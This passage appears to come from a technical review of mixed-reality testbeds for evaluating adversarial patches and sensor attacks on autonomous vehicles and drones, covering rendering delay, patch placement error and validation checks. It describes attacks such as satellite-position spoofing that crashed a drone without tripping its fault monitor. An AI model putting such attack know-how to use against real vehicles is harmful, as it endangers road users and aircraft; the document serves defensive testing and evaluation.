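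A mixed-reality platform that can alter camera images may still be run without them. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a platform at Mcity, a test track in Michigan, where a real car and simulated traffic share their positions and a program draws the virtual vehicles into the car's camera feed. For the demonstration in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), however, the team bypassed perception and gave the driving software the true positions of all objects. Such a run cannot test an adversarial patch, because no vision model processes an image of it.

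A track like this also allows the reverse arrangement, with a real printed sign and virtual traffic. The car's own camera would record the patch in real light, and a virtual car on the crossing road would show whether missing the sign leads to a collision. Every step from printing to braking would be real. The virtual traffic must not cover the sign or change the pixels around it.

Changing live images can also produce a purely digital attack. In *Learning When to Use Adaptive Adversarial Image Perturbations against Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a program altered the video from a small drone as it tracked a bottle, and the drone crashed after ten minutes of online training. The program could adapt its changes to each new image, which a printed object cannot do. A virtual sign can stand in for a real one only if it keeps the same pattern and stays at the same place in the scene throughout the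 drive.

### A real vehicle that receives simulated images

In this arrangement, the vehicle moves through an empty space while its software receives images of a simulated street. *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes a loop in which the simulator produces sensor data, the driving software decides what to do, the real steering and brakes respond, and the simulator updates the scene to match the vehicle's movement.

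*A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, from Boston University, does this indoors with small wheeled robots. Motion-capture cameras measure each robot's position and direction. Each robot has a digital twin in CARLA, a virtual vehicle whose movement comes entirely from the real robot rather than from CARLA's physics. Simulated cameras and laser scanners on the twin record the virtual street, and a central computer sends their data to the robot, which calculates its own steering and speed. Purely virtual vehicles share the same roads.

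The paper presents a general driving testbed. Its experiments test whether vehicles can merge and cross junctions without colliding, and none includes an adversarial object such as a sign or patch. With 5, 10 and 12 vehicles, every vehicle that used the team's controller reached its destination safely, compared with 50% to 77% for three simpler controllers. The closest thing to an attack is random noise of up to 5 m in the position readings. The paper gives no figures for delay.

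A tester could add an adversarial sign by changing a texture in CARLA. The twin's camera would record it, and the real robot would either brake or carry on. Three things would limit the result:

- **Braking.** A small robot does not brake like a car, so its stopping distance says little about road safety.
- **Images.** The robots receive ordinary CARLA images, which made the steering model in the Munich test fail even without a patch, so a clean run is essential.
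- **Scale.** If 1 m in the laboratory stands for 10 m on the virtual road, a tracking error of 5 mm becomes an error of 5 cm.

*MIXED-SENSE* (Pant, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a security test in which a drone is fed false satellite positions. The real drone flew inside a large motion-capture hall at Purdue University. The Gazebo simulator tracked it and calculated what a satellite receiver would report in the simulated surroundings. The team added a virtual attacking drone that recorded satellite signals and rebroadcast them to mislead the real one.

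The real drone drifted off course and crashed without triggering its fault monitor. In a second demonstration, the drone combined the false readings with positions from a network of cameras and corrected its path after a separate program detected the attack. Carrying out such an attack outdoors in a city could disrupt aircraft and other users of satellite navigation.

Demonstrations like these show that a mixed-reality test can follow an attack from a false sensor reading to a physical crash, though they do not give a success rate. The experiment involves no visual patch, but the framework can also simulate cameras, so a similar test with an adversarial object would be possible.

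### A real camera in front of a screen

A real camera can also film a simulated drive. The simulator shows a frame on a screen, the camera films it, and the driving computer processes the picture and sends steering and braking commands back to the simulator. The simulator then moves the car and shows the next frame. This tests the real lens, exposure control and image processing, but the screen limits the patch's brightness and colour, as described under *Running a physical trial*.

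Published patch tests with screens have usually shown only the patch or the sign, not a whole simulated street. Morgulis and colleagues displayed single signs on a television, and *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches on a phone screen that changed the steering of a small test vehicle.

To show a street at the right scale, the screen has to fill the same angle in the camera's view as the rendered scene does in the simulator. A 55-inch screen is about 1.22 m wide. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,280 pixels wide, the correct distance is

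$$d = \frac{1000 \times 1.22}{1280} \approx 0.95 \text{ m}$$

A camera that focuses on distant objects may blur a screen 0.95 m away, so the setup may need an extra lens. A stereo camera would measure every object on the screen as lying on a flat surface at that distance, which rules out most tests of systems that rely on depth.

Production vehicles are also harder to test this way because the real car stands still. The sign reader that Morgulis and colleagues tested, for example, works only while the car is moving, so a tester would have to supply speed signals that match the images. Even then, any braking would affect only the simulated car.

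### MetAdv: from simulator to vehicle

MetAdv, the platform by Liu and colleagues, comes closest to a mixed-reality test of adversarial objects. It has three layers:

- The top layer, built on CARLA 0.9.15, gives the tester standard commands for choosing an attack and running an evaluation.
- The middle layer sets up the scene, controls the simulated vehicles and imitates their sensors.
- The bottom layer passes the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles.

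MetAdv includes 23 digital attacks, which make tiny changes to sensor data, and 10 "physical" attacks, which put camouflage on objects. MetAdv renders this camouflage instead of printing it, so "physical" describes the type of attack. It combines two renderers in much the same way as the DCI dataset. The named attacks include FCA and DAS, two of the three that Zhang and colleagues tested on DCI.

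MetAdv can also use a large language model to generate dangerous behaviour for other vehicles, so an "adversarial" test on the platform may involve aggressive traffic and no camouflage.

In a test that uses the physical layer, the simulator renders the camouflaged object, and the driving model processes the image and sends a command to the real vehicle. Liu and colleagues call this a closed loop, but they do not explain how the vehicle's measured movement returns to the simulator. If it does not, the next image depends on the simulated car's movement alone. A real car that moves 3% faster than the simulated one would then be 3 m ahead by the time the simulated car had travelled 100 m.

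The vehicle also adds less to this kind of test than it may seem, because the attack has already succeeded or failed before the command leaves the simulator. The vehicle mainly shows how the car carries out that command. From 10 m/s, a car stops in 8.3 m if it brakes at 6 m/s² and in 12.5 m at 4 m/s². The tester could measure the car's braking in a few ordinary runs and enter the result into the simulator.

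The three-page MetAdv paper gives no attack success rates, delays or results from physical vehicles, and does not explain how simulated images or commands reach the software of the commercial cars it lists. MetAdv is therefore a design for mixed-reality tests and does not yet show what attacks do to real cars. Success in a simulator cannot show this either, because published attacks rarely worked on the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested.

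### How delay changes the result

The vehicle keeps moving while the system renders an image and sends it. At 10 m/s, the vehicle travels 1 m during a 100 ms delay. The table compares delays from several systems. *VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a test field where real and virtual vehicles share one digital map. In that paper, "adversarial testing" means aggressive driving by other vehicles and does not involve patches.

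| Source of delay or timing error | Time | Travel at 2 m/s | Travel at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| VP-AutoTest, clocks set over an ordinary network | 10 ms | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| MIXED-SENSE, simulated satellite reading | 27 ms | 5 cm | 27 cm |
| Sim-on-Wheels, drawing the virtual objects | 98 ms | 20 cm | 98 cm |
| VP-AutoTest, message from a roadside unit | up to 200 ms | 40 cm | 2 m |
| Sim-on-Wheels, from camera to command | 455 ms | 91 cm | 4.6 m |

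The Sim-on-Wheels renderer increases delay by 23% to 28% in the driving system with separate stages. Shen and colleagues report an 18% to 21% increase, but those percentages are the renderer's share of the total delay.

Rendering delay can make the car brake late. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² stops 0.7 m before the stop line if it detects the stop sign 9 m before the line. If the renderer adds 100 ms of delay, the car stops 0.3 m past the line. The baseline has to be a clean virtual sign shown through the same renderer, because comparing with a run past a real sign might lead a tester to blame the patch for the effect of the delay.

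Delay can also affect a model in ways that are harder to predict. Shen and colleagues trained their second driving system to imitate human drivers. It hit jaywalkers in 87.5% of runs with a clear view, often because it reacted late. The researchers suspect that the delay on the car differed from the delay in training. Such failures were uncommon when they checked the system on recordings.

A slow renderer may also reduce the number of frames. Sim-on-Wheels can drop to 10 frames per second. At that rate, a car driving at 10 m/s gets 40 frames between 50 m and 10 m from a sign, compared with 200 at 50 frames per second. Like a higher driving speed, a lower frame rate makes hiding attacks look stronger and appearing attacks look weaker.

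The shortest possible delay is not always best, because real sensors have delays too. In MIXED-SENSE, motion capture took about 6 ms, the simulator 16 ms and the wireless link 5 ms, for a measured total of 27 ms. The drone's software expects a satellite receiver to take about 100 ms and corrects for that, so Pant and colleagues added 73 ms. A tester can also add delay to a simulated camera, but only if it is faster than the real one. If it is slower, driving more slowly reduces how far the vehicle travels during the delay, but also gives the detector more frames.

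### Where the patch lands in the image

An error in the measured position of the camera moves the virtual patch in the image. For a sideways error $e$ at distance $Z$, with a focal length of $f$ pixels, the shift is

$$\Delta u = \frac{f\,e}{Z}$$

At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5 cm position error shifts a patch 10 m away by 5 pixels. A 20 cm sticker is 20 pixels wide at that distance, so it moves by a quarter of its width. At 50 m, the shift is 1 pixel and the sticker is 4 pixels wide, so the proportion is the same. Cui and colleagues position some of their digital twins to within 10 cm, which is accurate enough for a virtual car but could shift a 20 cm sticker by half its width.

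If the camera's measured direction is off by half a degree, every virtual object shifts by about 9 pixels, whatever its distance. That shift is 12% of the width of a 0.75 m stop sign at 10 m and 58% at 50 m.

Delay can also misplace a patch if the program draws it on a new image using an old camera position. Suppose a real sign stands 3 m to the side of the car's path and 10 m ahead. It should appear 1,000 × 3 / 10 = 300 pixels from the centre of the image. If the position is 100 ms old and the car is moving at 10 m/s, the program places the sign 11 m ahead and draws the patch 273 pixels from the centre, an error of 27 pixels, or more than a third of the sign's width. When the sign is 30 m ahead, the error is only about 3 pixels.

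Storing each image's capture time and using the camera position from that moment corrects the virtual object's placement, although the finished image still arrives late. Drawing the patch and sign as one virtual object also helps, because the patch then cannot slide across the sign.

A constant placement error resembles a badly mounted sticker, but an error that changes from frame to frame has no physical equivalent. *ALLUDE* (2026) describes a related problem in simulators that render a plain coloured area and add the patch afterwards. An error of a couple of pixels can make the patch look very different from one frame to the next, and according to the paper this leads testers to overestimate how well the attack works. One possible reason is that each small change gives the pattern another chance to work, which would help appearing attacks most.

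### Checks before trusting a result

The simplest check is to pass the live images through the renderer without adding anything. If the car drives differently from normal, the equipment is affecting the result.

The next run uses a clean virtual sign. The tester records the distance at which the software first detects it and compares this with the distance for a real clean sign in the same place. If the software detects the real sign at 40 m but the virtual one only at 25 m, the virtual test cannot show what a patch does between those distances. The tester should then do a run with a virtual size-matched control.

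Testers should make a printed copy of at least one virtual patched sign and have the car approach it along the same route at the same speed. Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ordinary obstacles. The outlines that a segmentation model drew around the real and virtual versions had an average overlap of 0.839, where 1 would be a perfect match. The car avoided a collision in both cases, but its final position differed by 1.09 m on average. The software never commanded more than 2 m/s, so the renderer's delay accounts for only about 0.2 m of that difference. A difference of 1 m hardly matters if a car drives straight through a junction, but it could affect whether the car stops before the line.

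An adversarial patch is a harder test of the rendering than an ordinary obstacle because its effect may depend on small details of colour and shape. The most useful patch to print is one that works only some of the time in the virtual test, since a patch that always works may keep working despite large rendering errors. Comparing the virtual patch with its printed copy takes more than a few drives. If the virtual patch hides the sign in 9 of 10 drives and the printed copy does so in 6 of 10, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if both had the same true success rate. Recording the distance at which the sign is first detected provides more information per drive than recording only whether it was detected.

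Cui and colleagues compared real and mixed-reality runs in five traffic situations, such as roundabouts and lane changes. The vehicles' movements in the two settings had correlations of 0.985 to 0.993, but the vehicles oscillated more in mixed reality, which the team attributes mainly to delay and simplified vehicle models. The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because vehicles performing the same manoeuvre move similarly anyway, and the team first stretched the recordings in time to line up matching moments. This alignment can remove the delay that a tester needs to find.

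The system should log delay by recording when the camera captured each image, the renderer finished, the model produced its output and the brakes received a command. These times can be compared only if the clocks agree, which is the main reason to synchronise them precisely. A quick independent check is to point the car's camera at a running millisecond clock, display the processed image beside the clock, and photograph both. The difference between the two readings is the delay from camera to display.

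Only 6 of the 235 studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues reported latency or running time as a measure. An average alone is not enough, because a few slow frames can matter a great deal if they occur just as the car has to start braking.
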